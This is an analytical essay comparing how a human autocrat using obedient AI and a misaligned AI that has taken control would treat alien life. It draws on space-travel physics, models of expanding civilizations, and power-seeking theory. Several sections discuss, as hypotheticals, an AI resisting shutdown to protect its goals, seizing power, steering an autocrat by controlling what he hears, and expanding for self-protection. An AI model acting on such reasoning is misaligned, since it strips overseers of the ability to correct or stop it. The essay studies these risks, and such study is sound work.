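# How an AI-empowered human autocracy and a misaligned AI would treat alien life

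## What is being compared, and what alien life might be met?

People who study AI risk worry that advanced AI could leave Earth's future under the lasting control of a single ruler. That ruler could be a person or small group who rules through obedient AI systems, or an AI system that obeys nobody and pursues goals its makers never intended. Most writing on either possibility concerns the fate of humanity, but both rulers could also send machines to other stars and eventually other galaxies, some of which may hold life. Few people have asked directly how each ruler would treat that life, or which would harm it more, so much of the answer has to come from the physics of space travel, the search for extraterrestrial life, the theory of what goals AI systems would pursue, and the history of conquest on Earth.

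### The two rulers

An AI-empowered autocracy is lasting rule by one person or a small group, enforced and administered by AI that obeys them. Past dictators depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order, and this limited what a dictator could do. AI that does all those jobs and obeys one person removes that limit. A misaligned AI here means an AI that has taken lasting control and pursues goals its makers did not intend. Those goals might be close to what people wanted, or they might be something no human would think worth having. Autocrats also vary, from paternal to sadistic.

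The two cases differ in who gives the orders. An AI that burns a planet because a tyrant told it to is working as designed, and the tyrant is at fault. A misaligned AI has no one above it. Predicting how aliens would be treated therefore requires understanding human psychology in the autocrat's case, and the motives that training happened to produce in the AI's. Some cases are borderline. If an autocrat only thinks he is in charge, while his AI chooses what he hears and steers what he commands, his regime belongs with misaligned AI. An AI that goes on enforcing a dead autocrat's wishes belongs with autocracy, and is an example of lock-in, the fixing of a ruler's values or institutions for a very long time.

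The comparison assumes that one of the two has already taken power, so how likely each is to do so does not matter. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by Forethought, similarly asks which takeover would be worse if it happened. Assuming a takeover also narrows which AIs and humans are being compared. If an AI seized power, its training failed at least to make it accept human control. A human who seized power is probably more self-obsessed and ruthless than most people. Davidson leans toward thinking the human takeover would be worse, but he judges by human moral standards and does not consider extraterrestrials, so a reader could accept his argument and still expect the AI to treat aliens worse.

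### Kinds of life and kinds of harm

Alien life could be microbes, animals, civilizations confined to their own planet, or peer civilizations, meaning aliens (or an AI that aliens built) about as powerful as the ruler who meets them. The first three count as weaker alien life, since they could not resist an arriving power.

Harm means something different for each kind of life. Microbes, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing, so a ruler who sterilizes a microbial world causes no suffering, but destroys a form of life that may exist nowhere else, along with whatever it would have become. A visitor who wiped out Earth's first cells nearly four billion years ago would have prevented all later life, including human beings. Animals can presumably suffer, so a ruler could also breed them in huge numbers for some purpose and keep them in misery, which may be worse than killing them.

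A planet-bound civilization has more to lose. A ruler could kill its members, make them suffer, or subjugate them by governing them, putting them to work or forbidding them to develop. It could also take away their future without ever landing on their planet, by occupying every star around them so that they have nowhere to go. With peers, the danger is war, and threats that one side may have to carry out. Both sides can be harmed, and so can weaker life caught between them.

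### How either ruler could travel

Either ruler could cross space with few resources and no crew by sending self-replicating probes. These spacecraft land on an asteroid or planet, build copies of themselves from material they find there and send the copies onward. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send such probes to every galaxy still within reach.

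Their scheme starts on Mercury with one square kilometer of solar panels, which power mining machines. The mined rock and metal become solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, and these beam power back for more mining. Turning material into working collectors takes five years, but growth is exponential, so the mining uses up Mercury in about 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud that catches most of the Sun's light. The swarm powers electromagnetic guns that fire the probes out of the solar system.

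Stopping is harder than starting. The launcher stays at home, but each probe must carry its own brakes, and the relativistic rocket equation gives the price:

Δv = c · tanh[ (I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁) ]

Here Δv is the speed the probe must shed, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the probe's mass before braking, m₁ is the mass that arrives, and I measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part that arrives weighs 30 grams, including its AI, partly because a one-gram acorn can build an oak. For a fission rocket, I/c is about 0.04. Shedding half the speed of light then takes a starting mass about a million times the final mass, so a 30-gram payload needs a probe of about 31 tonnes, which they round up to 35. Better rockets allow higher speeds.

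| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Probe mass at launch | Farthest reach, at today's distances | Galaxies within reach | Time the swarm must run to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

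These times allow for sending two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, because a collision with a speck of dust can destroy a probe.

Nobody can build any of this today, and some parts are less certain than others. If the arriving machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launches at these three speeds would take between about 900 and 11,000 years of the swarm's output, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg worry more about dust and rocket efficiency. If there were ten times as much coarse dust between the galaxies as they assume, it would be doubtful that the machines could even get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

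Neither ruler has an obvious physical advantage in spreading through space, though either might choose not to. An autocrat could stay at home and send obedient AI. If computers can run human minds, he could also travel as data, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could store the brains of everyone in Britain. Distance would not necessarily weaken a ruler's control. The probes fly straight to their targets, so only two or three generations of copies separate the farthest colony from home, and the ruler's goals have few chances to change along the way.

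A ruler using the same engineering could destroy life without meaning to. A swarm uses less than a thousandth of the solar system's planetary mass, so an arriving probe could build one without touching an inhabited planet. But a complete swarm at the distance of Mercury's orbit would block starlight from every planet farther out, and anything there that lived on that light would die.

### Why speed counts for so much

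A ruler that spreads in all directions at speed v holds a ball of volume (4/3)π(vt)³ after time t, so the volume it covers in a given time is proportional to the cube of its speed. At 0.9 of light speed, it covers about 5.8 times the volume it would cover at 0.5, since (0.9/0.5)³ ≈ 5.8. If life is equally common everywhere, it also meets about 5.8 times as many living worlds. A late start matters much less. A delay of a thousand years reduces the volume covered after 100 million years by about 0.003 percent.

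The final number of galaxies reached in the table rises even faster than the cube of the probes' speed. Going from 50 to 99 percent of light speed multiplies the number by almost 36, while the cube alone would give 7.8. This happens because space expands while the probes coast. A coasting probe gradually slows relative to the galaxies around it, and one that set out at half light speed loses a much larger share of its speed than one that set out close to light speed. Machines that stop along the way, build a new launcher and set off again at full speed avoid this loss, so the number of galaxies they reach grows with the cube of their speed. In either case, a modest difference in how fast the two rulers choose to travel could outweigh a fairly large difference in how they behave on arrival.

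### When the meetings would come

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known model of when expanding civilizations would meet. The model, by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors, assumes that life must pass several very unlikely steps to become a civilization. With n such steps, the chance of finishing by time t rises as tⁿ, so most civilizations should appear long after today, around small stars that outlive the Sun. Humanity therefore looks strangely early. The paper's proposed explanation is that some civilizations are "loud", meaning that they expand fast, visibly change the space they hold and stop newcomers from arising there. A species that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before loud civilizations filled it. The model has three parameters. The first is n, for which Earth's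 history suggests a middle estimate of 6. The second is how often loud civilizations arise, which follows from treating humanity's date as typical of the dates at which they begin. The third is their expansion speed, which the empty sky suggests is more than half the speed of light. Slow expanders would be visible as enormous patches in the sky, while fast ones arrive soon after their light does, leaving few places from which anyone could see them coming. On these assumptions, loud civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and humanity's descendants, if they expand, would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

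Either ruler would therefore go a very long time without meeting an equal, and neighbors would stop its expansion well before it reached its physical limits. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each loud civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, while Armstrong and Sandberg put 116 million within reach of even their slowest probes. The real gap is wider than these figures show, because Hanson and colleagues also count small galaxies.

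Inside that territory the ruler would meet only weaker life, and the model gives a rough idea of how much. If R quiet civilizations, which never expand, arise for every loud one, then an average loud civilization's territory contains about R of them, living or dead. If R is 1,000 and each lasts a million years, then by a rough calculation fewer than one, on average, would be alive when the probes arrived, and the rest would be ruins. For even one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way, R would have to be above 10,000. Simpler life needs fewer of the unlikely steps, so it ought to be more common, perhaps vastly more. Most of the alien life that either ruler met would therefore probably be microbes, with animals on some worlds and living civilizations on very few.

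The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has made a looser guess that the nearest advanced aliens are more than 100 million light-years away. Soares adds a rule of thumb that aliens' head start in years should not exceed their distance in light-years. Aliens who evolved a billion years before humans are probably more than a billion light-years away, because if they were closer they could have reached us by now. The guess fits Hanson's dates, since two frontiers each advancing at half light speed would close a gap of 200 million light-years in 200 million years. But it does little to confirm those dates, because Soares acknowledges drawing heavily on Hanson's ideas.

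Both estimates rely on the fact that we see no alien civilizations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without the conspicuous use of energy that astronomers look for, so seeing no frontier is only weak evidence that none exists. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly thought that colonizing the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility and grant that it would leave the speed of expansion unknown. This would affect the estimated dates of meeting less than the estimated distances, because in their model slower civilizations start closer together and take about the same time to meet.

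The philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity is more likely than not alone in the "affectable universe", the part that anything leaving Earth could ever influence, though he calls the presence of aliens quite a plausible possibility. His view appears in a reply included in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, an overview of the debate. If humanity is alone there, no war with alien peers will happen, and only simpler alien life is at stake.

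Nobody has confirmed life beyond Earth, but there are candidates. On Mars, the Perseverance rover has made hundreds of detections of complex organic carbon in two mudstones, as *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (Gohd, 2026) reported. The carbon could come from ancient microbes or from ordinary chemistry, and only samples brought back to Earth can settle which, according to *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026). The James Webb Space Telescope picked up tentative signs of gases that marine microbes make on Earth, coming from K2-18 b, a possibly ocean-covered planet 124 light-years away. *Astronomers searching for alien life aimed the James Webb Space Telescope* (Space Daily, 2026) describes months of argument over whether the gases are there at all. Such claims can be wrong because astronomers who do not understand a planet's star well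 enough can misread the planet's chemistry, as *The hunt for extraterrestrial life is fundamentally flawed. But there's a fix* (Freckelton, 2026) points out. A probe at half light speed would reach K2-18 b in about 250 years. If there are microbes there, or still alive under the surface of Mars, either ruler would have to decide what to do about them very early in this timetable.

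## Would a misaligned AI expand through space without limit?

Either ruler could physically reach millions of galaxies, but a misaligned AI would also need a reason to send the probes. Many people who write about AI risk think almost any goal would give it one. Their argument is strong if the AI can always serve its goal better with more matter. It is weaker if a few galaxies would be enough, although the AI might still expand to protect itself.

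### Why very different goals could lead to space

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems of many designs would protect themselves and their goals from interference, acquire resources and use them efficiently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) built on this with two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI might care about nothing except calculating more digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have the same reasons to seek resources, security and survival.

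An AI with the goal of calculating digits of pi will find more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down. It would stop calculating digits if someone gave it a different goal, so it also has a reason to protect the goal it has. Faster computers and more energy would let it calculate more digits per second, which gives it a reason to improve its technology and gather matter to build with. Earth and the Sun contain a limited amount of matter and energy, so it has a reason to expand to other stars. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would have the same reasons.

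Bostrom argues that even an AI with no rivals would have reason to accumulate more than a modest amount. People usually stop accumulating at some point, and much of what they accumulate is for status, but an AI with advanced technology could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything, including backup systems and defenses. Even a small benefit could justify spreading through space, because the AI would only have to build and launch one working self-replicating probe, and the probe's copies would continue the spread. Bostrom expects a sphere of machinery to grow outward from the home planet until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach.

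He allows for exceptions. Expansion might not be worthwhile for an AI that needs a lot of resources to build probes, an AI that starts late might find everything taken, and an AI's final goal might rule out some technologies. He also says that nobody fully understands how the possibility of powerful rivals would change an AI's reasoning.

### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put part of this argument on a mathematical footing. They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each of which pays a reward, and that always follows the best possible plan. They define the power that a state s gives the agent as

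POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E averages over the different sets of rewards the agent might have. Power is thus the agent's average ability to achieve the different goals it might have.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down is stuck in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

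Turner and colleagues then ask what an agent would do under most reward functions, meaning most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 1,000 possible end states, it would choose shutdown in one case out of 1,000. The theorems extend this idea to more complicated environments and show that, under certain symmetries, the agent does best by keeping its options open for most reward functions.

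These theorems fall well short of proving that an AI would colonize the universe. They cover perfect decision-makers in finite models, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned behavior. The theorems also count every shuffle of the rewards equally, while real developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources.

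The theorems also show which options an agent would prefer, but not how strongly. In the random-reward example, an agent that can move freely among n resting places has a power of n/(n + 1). With 1,000 places, its power is about 0.999, and a million more places would add less than 0.001. Such an agent would prefer more options but would have little reason to cross the universe for them.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues against predicting what an AI would seek by counting the states available to it. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that an agent can wander through forever but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem most reward functions would send the agent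 there, and developers could make a dangerous AI harmless by showing it how to get there. One could object that a clever AI would notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI would want, and the shutdown result is much weaker. The same problem applies to galaxies, since for some goals a million of them might be a million copies of the same option.

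### A goal that ten galaxies would satisfy

How far an AI would expand depends heavily on how much it values additional resources. Let R be the resources it holds, measured in galaxies. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might value its resources at R, so that each galaxy adds as much value as the last. An AI with a satiable goal, one that limited resources satisfy almost fully, might value them at 1 − e^(−R). Between these, the value could grow logarithmically with R.

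| Goal | Value with 1 galaxy | Value with 10 galaxies | Value with 116 million galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, R | 1 | 10 | 116 million |
| Logarithmic, ln(1 + R) | 0.69 | 2.40 | 18.6 |
| Satiable, 1 − e^(−R) | 0.63 | 0.99995 | almost exactly 1 |

The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for how many galaxies their slowest probes could reach. The satiable formula would fit an AI that wants one particular thing to happen at least once and has an independent 63 percent chance of success with each galaxy's resources. After ten galaxies, it would almost certainly have succeeded, and all the other galaxies in the universe could add only about 0.00005 to the value.

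That AI may still expand to protect what it has. If it faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of someday losing everything, halving that risk would add about 0.0005 to its expected value. This is roughly eleven times what it could gain directly from an infinite number of further galaxies. It therefore has a good reason to build distant outposts, spare copies or a wide buffer zone if they would halve the risk.

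Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. It might have miscounted, so it could use more resources to check, and then to check again. Each check would be worth far less than the one before, but if using resources had no downside for the AI, it would have no reason to stop. This reply depends heavily on there being no downside. A slight preference for leaving things alone would outweigh the value of a hundredth recount, but it would barely affect what the paperclip maximizer does.

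### Goals limited in time or place

A misaligned AI's expansion would be limited if its goal had a time limit. An AI that cared only about the next thousand years could use only the resources it reached in that time. Even at half the speed of light, its probes would travel no more than 500 light-years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so life in other galaxies would be safe from it.

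Bostrom considers a gentler limit, an AI that discounts the future by a fixed percentage each year. He argues that distant rewards wouldn't stop it from expanding, because discounting also shrinks the value of the resources needed to launch a probe in the far future, so an expansion that is worthwhile today will remain worthwhile. But the AI uses those resources at launch and gains nothing until the probe arrives, so it discounts the gains further for the length of the journey. On long journeys, this can make the gains enormously smaller relative to the resources used.

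The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take about five million years to reach it. Andromeda has roughly a trillion stars, with a combined mass more than 10³⁷ times that of two of Armstrong and Sandberg's slow probes. Even if the AI valued matter in proportion to its mass, at a discount rate above about 0.002 percent a year the galaxy would be worth less to it than the probes. A slightly impatient AI could still cross the Milky Way one star at a time, because each hop would take only years or decades, so it might fill its own galaxy and go no farther.

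A goal that concerns only one place restrains an AI less. Bostrom imagines an AI that cares only about its home planet. It could still use matter from elsewhere to build defenses around the planet and computers to work out how best to run it. Much like an AI with a satiable goal, it would expand as long as a little more safety or better planning was worth the resources. Only a goal that penalized interfering elsewhere would firmly keep the AI at home, and an AI could have such a goal by accident or by design.

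### Would caution keep it at home?

Expansion is a gamble, and an AI's willingness to take it depends on the kind of goal it has. The open-ended AI would stake everything it had on a coin toss if winning would more than double its galaxies. Once the satiable AI had ten galaxies, it would refuse any gamble with more than about a one-in-22,000 chance of losing them all, no matter how many more it could win.

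Sending out probes could go badly wrong. The probes might alert a stronger civilization, or distant copies of the AI might develop other goals and turn against the original. Bostrom notes that a ruler unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could make its breakup worse. He also thinks an AI would usually try to keep its goals from changing, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require this. If they are right, an AI has more reason to worry about what goals its colonies will have in a million years.

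An AI that stayed in a small region would also be taking a risk. Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding aliens could arrive within a few hundred million years, and the AI would then have nowhere to retreat. A cautious AI would have to compare this danger with the dangers of expanding, and nobody knows which is greater.

The AI might also wait and expand only when it saw a rival. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, by the physicist S. Jay Olson (2017), gives formulas for how much volume it would lose by waiting. The paper assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it and that civilizations neither share nor fight. Suppose the AI sees a rival start to expand three billion light-years away and launches its own probes at once, with both sides traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light. By Olson's formulas, the AI ends up with only about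 6 percent of the volume it would have held without a rival. An AI with open-ended goals would count that as a disaster. But at the density of galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg use, that volume still contains nearly 400 million galaxies, so an AI that needed only ten could wait.

A rival expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after its light did, so the AI might not see it until it was too late to respond. If the rival were also willing to fight, the AI would want defenses in place long before it could see the rival coming. Defense could therefore push even an AI that needed only limited resources for its goals to expand early, but how far it would go depends on how it judged the threat.

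### What if the AI's desires were random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that instrumental convergence predicts much. He separates two claims that people often confuse: that having resources would be useful, and that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do many things, but he does not try to become one because he would rather spend his time in other ways.

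To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and gives every way the world could turn out an independent, random score for how much Sia would like it. In a one-off choice between any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or several choices in a row, Sia leans toward leaving less to chance, keeping its current desires and having more choices later.

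The last of these tendencies, favoring options that leave more choices for later, shows up in a game where Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, only one of the ten possible plans takes the first prize and stops, so Sia will probably wait. But Gallow finds no general tendency to gather resources, and favoring later choices does not amount to wanting safety, since Sia might well play a round of Russian roulette if surviving it opened up further choices.

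One reply is that expansion would have almost no downside for an AI in control of a solar system. Gallow anticipates this and answers that a downside is whatever an agent does not want, so the reply already assumes something about Sia's desires. For example, Sia might hate to interrupt its work for even a second.

A better reply is that few real goals work like Gallow's random scores. Gallow scores every outcome independently, so knowing that Sia likes a world with a million paperclips reveals nothing about whether it would like one with two million. Training would probably produce goals that treat similar outcomes similarly, even if nobody intended those goals. If an AI values the amount of something, more matter usually lets it make more, so it is more likely to gather resources than to leave them. Gallow's result does show that not knowing an AI's goals is no basis for predicting that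 it will expand. That prediction needs some reason to think the goal is open-ended.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) shows that power is useful for most goals under several natural definitions, but also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. The kind of power an AI would seek depends on how hard it is to please. An AI that finds most outcomes nearly ideal would mainly want protection against the few terrible ones, while an AI that finds most outcomes nearly worthless would want to bring about the few good ones. This fits the difference between the two formulas, since the satiable AI would expand mainly for security and the open-ended one to get more of what it values.

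Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts behavior best when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, unless the agent's prospects are already very good without that power. This exception matters more for expansion than for takeover. Before taking control, even an easily satisfied AI might seek power to prevent humans from shutting it down. Once in control, it could have excellent prospects without sending any probes into space.

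Thorstad draws a similar distinction between finding power useful, seeking some of it and seeking so much that it causes a catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which can seek power without destroying every competitor. An AI that has taken lasting control of Earth has shown it will go further than most people or countries do. But it may have taken control because humans were a threat, and that motive would give it no reason to seize a galaxy that was lifeless or had only microbes.

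### One accident or a universal rule

Olson argues from instrumental convergence that a superintelligence might expand through space even if the species that built it wanted nothing from the rest of the universe. If most advanced aliens were like this but one such species carelessly built a superintelligence, the resulting expansion could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. A few accidents could therefore reshape the universe more than the intentions of all the peaceful species combined.

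Olson's argument shows how much could follow from one misaligned AI, but it adds no independent evidence that such an AI would expand. Olson takes that premise from Omohundro and Bostrom, so any weakness in the premise also weakens the argument. If most accidents produced AIs with deadlines or easily satisfied goals, few of those AIs would expand far enough to be visible from another galaxy.

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2026), Daniel Vallstrom argues that advanced AIs may have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies. This could help explain why we see no sign of old civilizations, if they are common. He argues that morality evolved because cooperation helps individuals survive. A forager who has more food than she can use loses little by sharing it, and the person she helps may save her life on a bad day. AIs that compete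 and reproduce would face the same pressure to cooperate. Extra resources would also benefit them less and less, as happens with people, whose reported life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of their income.

The part of this argument about cooperation fits a society of AIs better than a single ruling AI. An AI that has taken lasting control has nobody nearby whose help it needs, and it might not meet an equal for hundreds of millions of years. It could also have got its goals from a training accident, without a long history of competing and cooperating with other AIs.

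Diminishing returns would not necessarily stop it either. Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing only if they grow more slowly than every root of the resources used (the square root, the cube root and so on), as logarithms do. Yet the logarithmic AI in the table would gain nearly seven times as much by going from ten galaxies to 116 million as it got from the first ten. The launches would take half an hour of a Dyson swarm's power, so the AI would have a strong reason to expand unless it had some other reason to hold back. Human life satisfaction also gives no reason to think that an AI which counts paperclips would lose interest in them.

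Vallstrom's best evidence is that we see no sign of alien civilizations. If old civilizations and their AIs are common, something must stop nearly all of them from expanding visibly, and a shared tendency to cooperate and be satisfied would do that. But the tendency would have to be almost universal, because one exception could have filled the galaxy long ago. Vallstrom estimates that machines starting near the center of the Milky Way could colonize all of it in about 500,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. Hanson and colleagues' model, in which expanding civilizations are rare and distant, explains the same observation without any such tendency, so the observation can't show whether an AI from Earth would refrain from expanding. Vallstrom also applies his argument to old biological societies, so even if he is right, his argument gives little reason to expect a misaligned AI to hold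 back more than a human ruler would.

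## Would a human autocrat with advanced AI expand as far?

A human autocrat's personal wants are much easier to meet than a paperclip maximizer's. One planet could supply all the luxury he had time to enjoy. An autocrat who wanted only comfort would be like an AI with a satiable goal, with little reason to leave the solar system except for safety. But people who fight their way to power usually want more than comfort, and some of what they want has no obvious limit.

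### Why an autocrat might want other stars

Genghis Khan built the largest land empire in history, yet he does not seem to have been short of land. Scharf (2019), in *Galactic Extremism*, makes the same point about the Romans, the Russians and the British, who all wanted more wealth and power when they already had plenty. He suspects that population growth may never push a species into space, but that a threat to its survival or a few ruthless individuals with a fixed idea might. Anyone who seized control of Earth would probably be one of those individuals. However, Scharf's examples are all empires that did expand, so we can learn little from them about how often powerful rulers choose to expand.

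A ruler who wanted to be remembered would have a reason to expand into space, because staying home would leave him a poor memorial. In *Our Future*, a collection of his blog posts, Robin Hanson writes that if a civilization stays home, expanding aliens would pass through in about a billion years and study whatever relics had survived, perhaps on the Moon or Mars, mainly to learn what other aliens might be like.

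Fear of alien rivals could also lead an autocrat to expand. Hanson points out in the same collection that a young civilization must decide how much to fear such rivals long before it knows anything about them. He worries that this fear could lead many civilizations to accept a strong central government that can tax its whole territory and send the proceeds to a distant border. An autocracy would already have a strong government and would need only the territory.

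Even a ruler with no desire to expand might colonize space early and decide later what to do with it. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Jim Buhler calls this the convergent preemptive colonization argument, since agents with very different values might all colonize early to avoid falling behind. The autocrat has no rivals left on Earth, so this motive depends on how seriously he takes the possibility of competition from aliens he has never seen.

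Ideology may be the strongest motive for expansion, because an ideologue does not need to control the result. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, an Arb Research post, compares a government that wants power with one that wants resources used for some purpose, such as creating as many happy lives as possible. A colony that nobody on Earth can govern may still create happy lives, but it adds nothing to the power of the government that founded it. A ruler who wants temples around every star therefore has an open-ended goal, much like the paperclip maximizer's, while a ruler who only wants to be obeyed has less reason to found colonies that might not obey him.

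### Orders that take years to arrive

People on Earth have governed at a distance even when messages were slow. According to The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, ancient Israelite communities relied on runners for laws, warnings and the dates of their festivals. Spain held the Philippines for centuries, even when a letter from Madrid could take more than a year to arrive.

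Distances in space are far greater than on Earth, and a colony with self-replicating machines can grow very fast while the ruler waits for news. If a colony d light-years away revolts, the news takes d years to reach him. A force traveling at a fraction v of the speed of light then needs another d/v years to get there, so the rebels have d(1 + 1/v) years to prepare. At half the speed of light, that is three years for every light-year of distance.

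| Where the colony is | Distance in light-years | Years to send an order and hear back | Years from revolt to the arrival of a force at half light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 | 8 | 13 |
| A star somewhat farther out | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A more distant star | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| The far edge of the Milky Way | 75,000 | 150,000 | 225,000 |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 5 million | 7.5 million |

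On Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, rebels ten light-years away could have a Dyson swarm well under way by the time anyone came to punish them.

*Xenology*, a study of possible alien societies, concludes that empire is virtually impossible if nothing travels faster than light. It quotes a science fiction writer who thought that punitive expeditions would be ruinously expensive and would end up punishing the rebels' grandchildren. The point about grandchildren assumes that people still die of old age, which may not be true of a society with advanced AI, but the expeditions would still be expensive. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, also considers legal limits, including the Outer Space Treaty's restrictions on states extending their territory into space, but these would do little to constrain a ruler who controls every court on Earth.

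Borisenko (2026) makes the most sweeping version of this argument in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. He states that a home planet loses control of interstellar expansion almost immediately, and that any civilization will realize this while planning its first mission. The colonists would evolve to be better at expanding than the people who stayed behind, and could eventually defeat them in a war. Borisenko still expects civilizations to expand, but he expects them to give up on ruling their colonies and cooperate with them instead, since planets that defend one another would outlast hostile planets without allies.

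Borisenko asserts the loss of control without modeling it. The argument about evolution applies to living settlers who reproduce with variation, but machines that copy their software exactly would not evolve that way. His conclusion also suits a civilization that can live with equals, whereas an autocrat who could not might accept the same premises and decide never to launch anything.

### Forbidding colonies

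Hanson argues that a central government might make that decision. Within a single star system, one government can rule everything because messages arrive within hours and it can easily see and shoot at almost anything. This gets much harder once self-sufficient colonies at other stars can grow as fast as the home system. A government could try to control them by putting political officers on every ship, watching everyone and threatening to destroy rebels from a distance. Hanson thinks it would be far easier to ban substantial colonies altogether. The ban would protect the leaders' status and prevent people from escaping their rules by moving away.

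Hanson made this argument as part of his best attempt to explain UFOs as alien visitors, though he does not think the explanation is good enough to make such visitors likely. The argument about colonies does not depend on UFOs, and it fits an autocrat better than it fits most governments because he has more status to lose than anyone. People with kinder motives have reached a similar conclusion. *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* proposes a ban because the speed of light would otherwise split humanity into competing factions that nobody could ever reunite.

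A ban would have to last, though, because expansion could begin the first time someone lifted it. If whoever is in charge has a one-in-1,000 chance of lifting the ban each century, there is a 63 percent chance that someone will lift it within 100,000 years. Starting 100,000 years late would reduce the volume the expansion could cover after 100 million years by only about 0.3 percent. Hanson also expects a government that never faces competition to decay over millions of years as it piles new rules on old ones. That decay might make it too clumsy to organize an expansion, but it might also make it too clumsy to prevent one.

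The Arb Research post suggests that rulers who want resources but fear colonies could send machines to mine other star systems and ship the material home, without founding any society that might break away. This would waste some of what the machines collect, and the machines might be easier to attack than a settled colony, but the ruler would keep direct control of whatever arrived. Hanson guesses that moving bulk resources at more than about 2 percent of the speed of light could be extremely expensive. At that speed, a shipment would take 500 years from a star ten light-years away and 125 million years from Andromeda, so a ruler who wanted everything brought home would have little use for other galaxies.

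The autocrat's machines would still have to be trustworthy, because a mining machine that can copy itself, build launchers and travel to the next star has nearly everything it would need to start a breakaway colony, except the goal of doing so. Any life in the systems these machines mined would be in as much danger as if settlers had come.

### Would loyal AI solve the problem?

Past emperors had to govern their provinces through people with ambitions of their own. An autocrat with advanced AI could use AI governors that have no such ambitions. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how such a ruler could achieve lock-in. He trains an AI to enforce a constitution, gives it command of the army and police, and stores copies of it in several places. As the working AIs learn and change, he reloads the stored original to check that they still have the same goals.

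None of this needs a signal from Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes something similar for space, though to prevent lawlessness rather than to help a tyrant. Punishment from another galaxy would come millions of years too late, so every probe would carry a superintelligent AI able to overpower anyone in the colony the probe founded. No probe could leave that colony without a copy of the AI. These nightwatchmen would enforce a few rules, such as respecting other colonies' property and not creating suffering on an enormous scale, and otherwise leave people alone. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the rules would stay narrow. An autocrat could use the same design with rules as broad as he liked.

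If this worked, he would no longer need to ban colonies. A commenter on the Arb Research post objected that locked-in values weaken the post's case for shipping resources home, and the author agreed that very strong lock-in would make settlement more likely.

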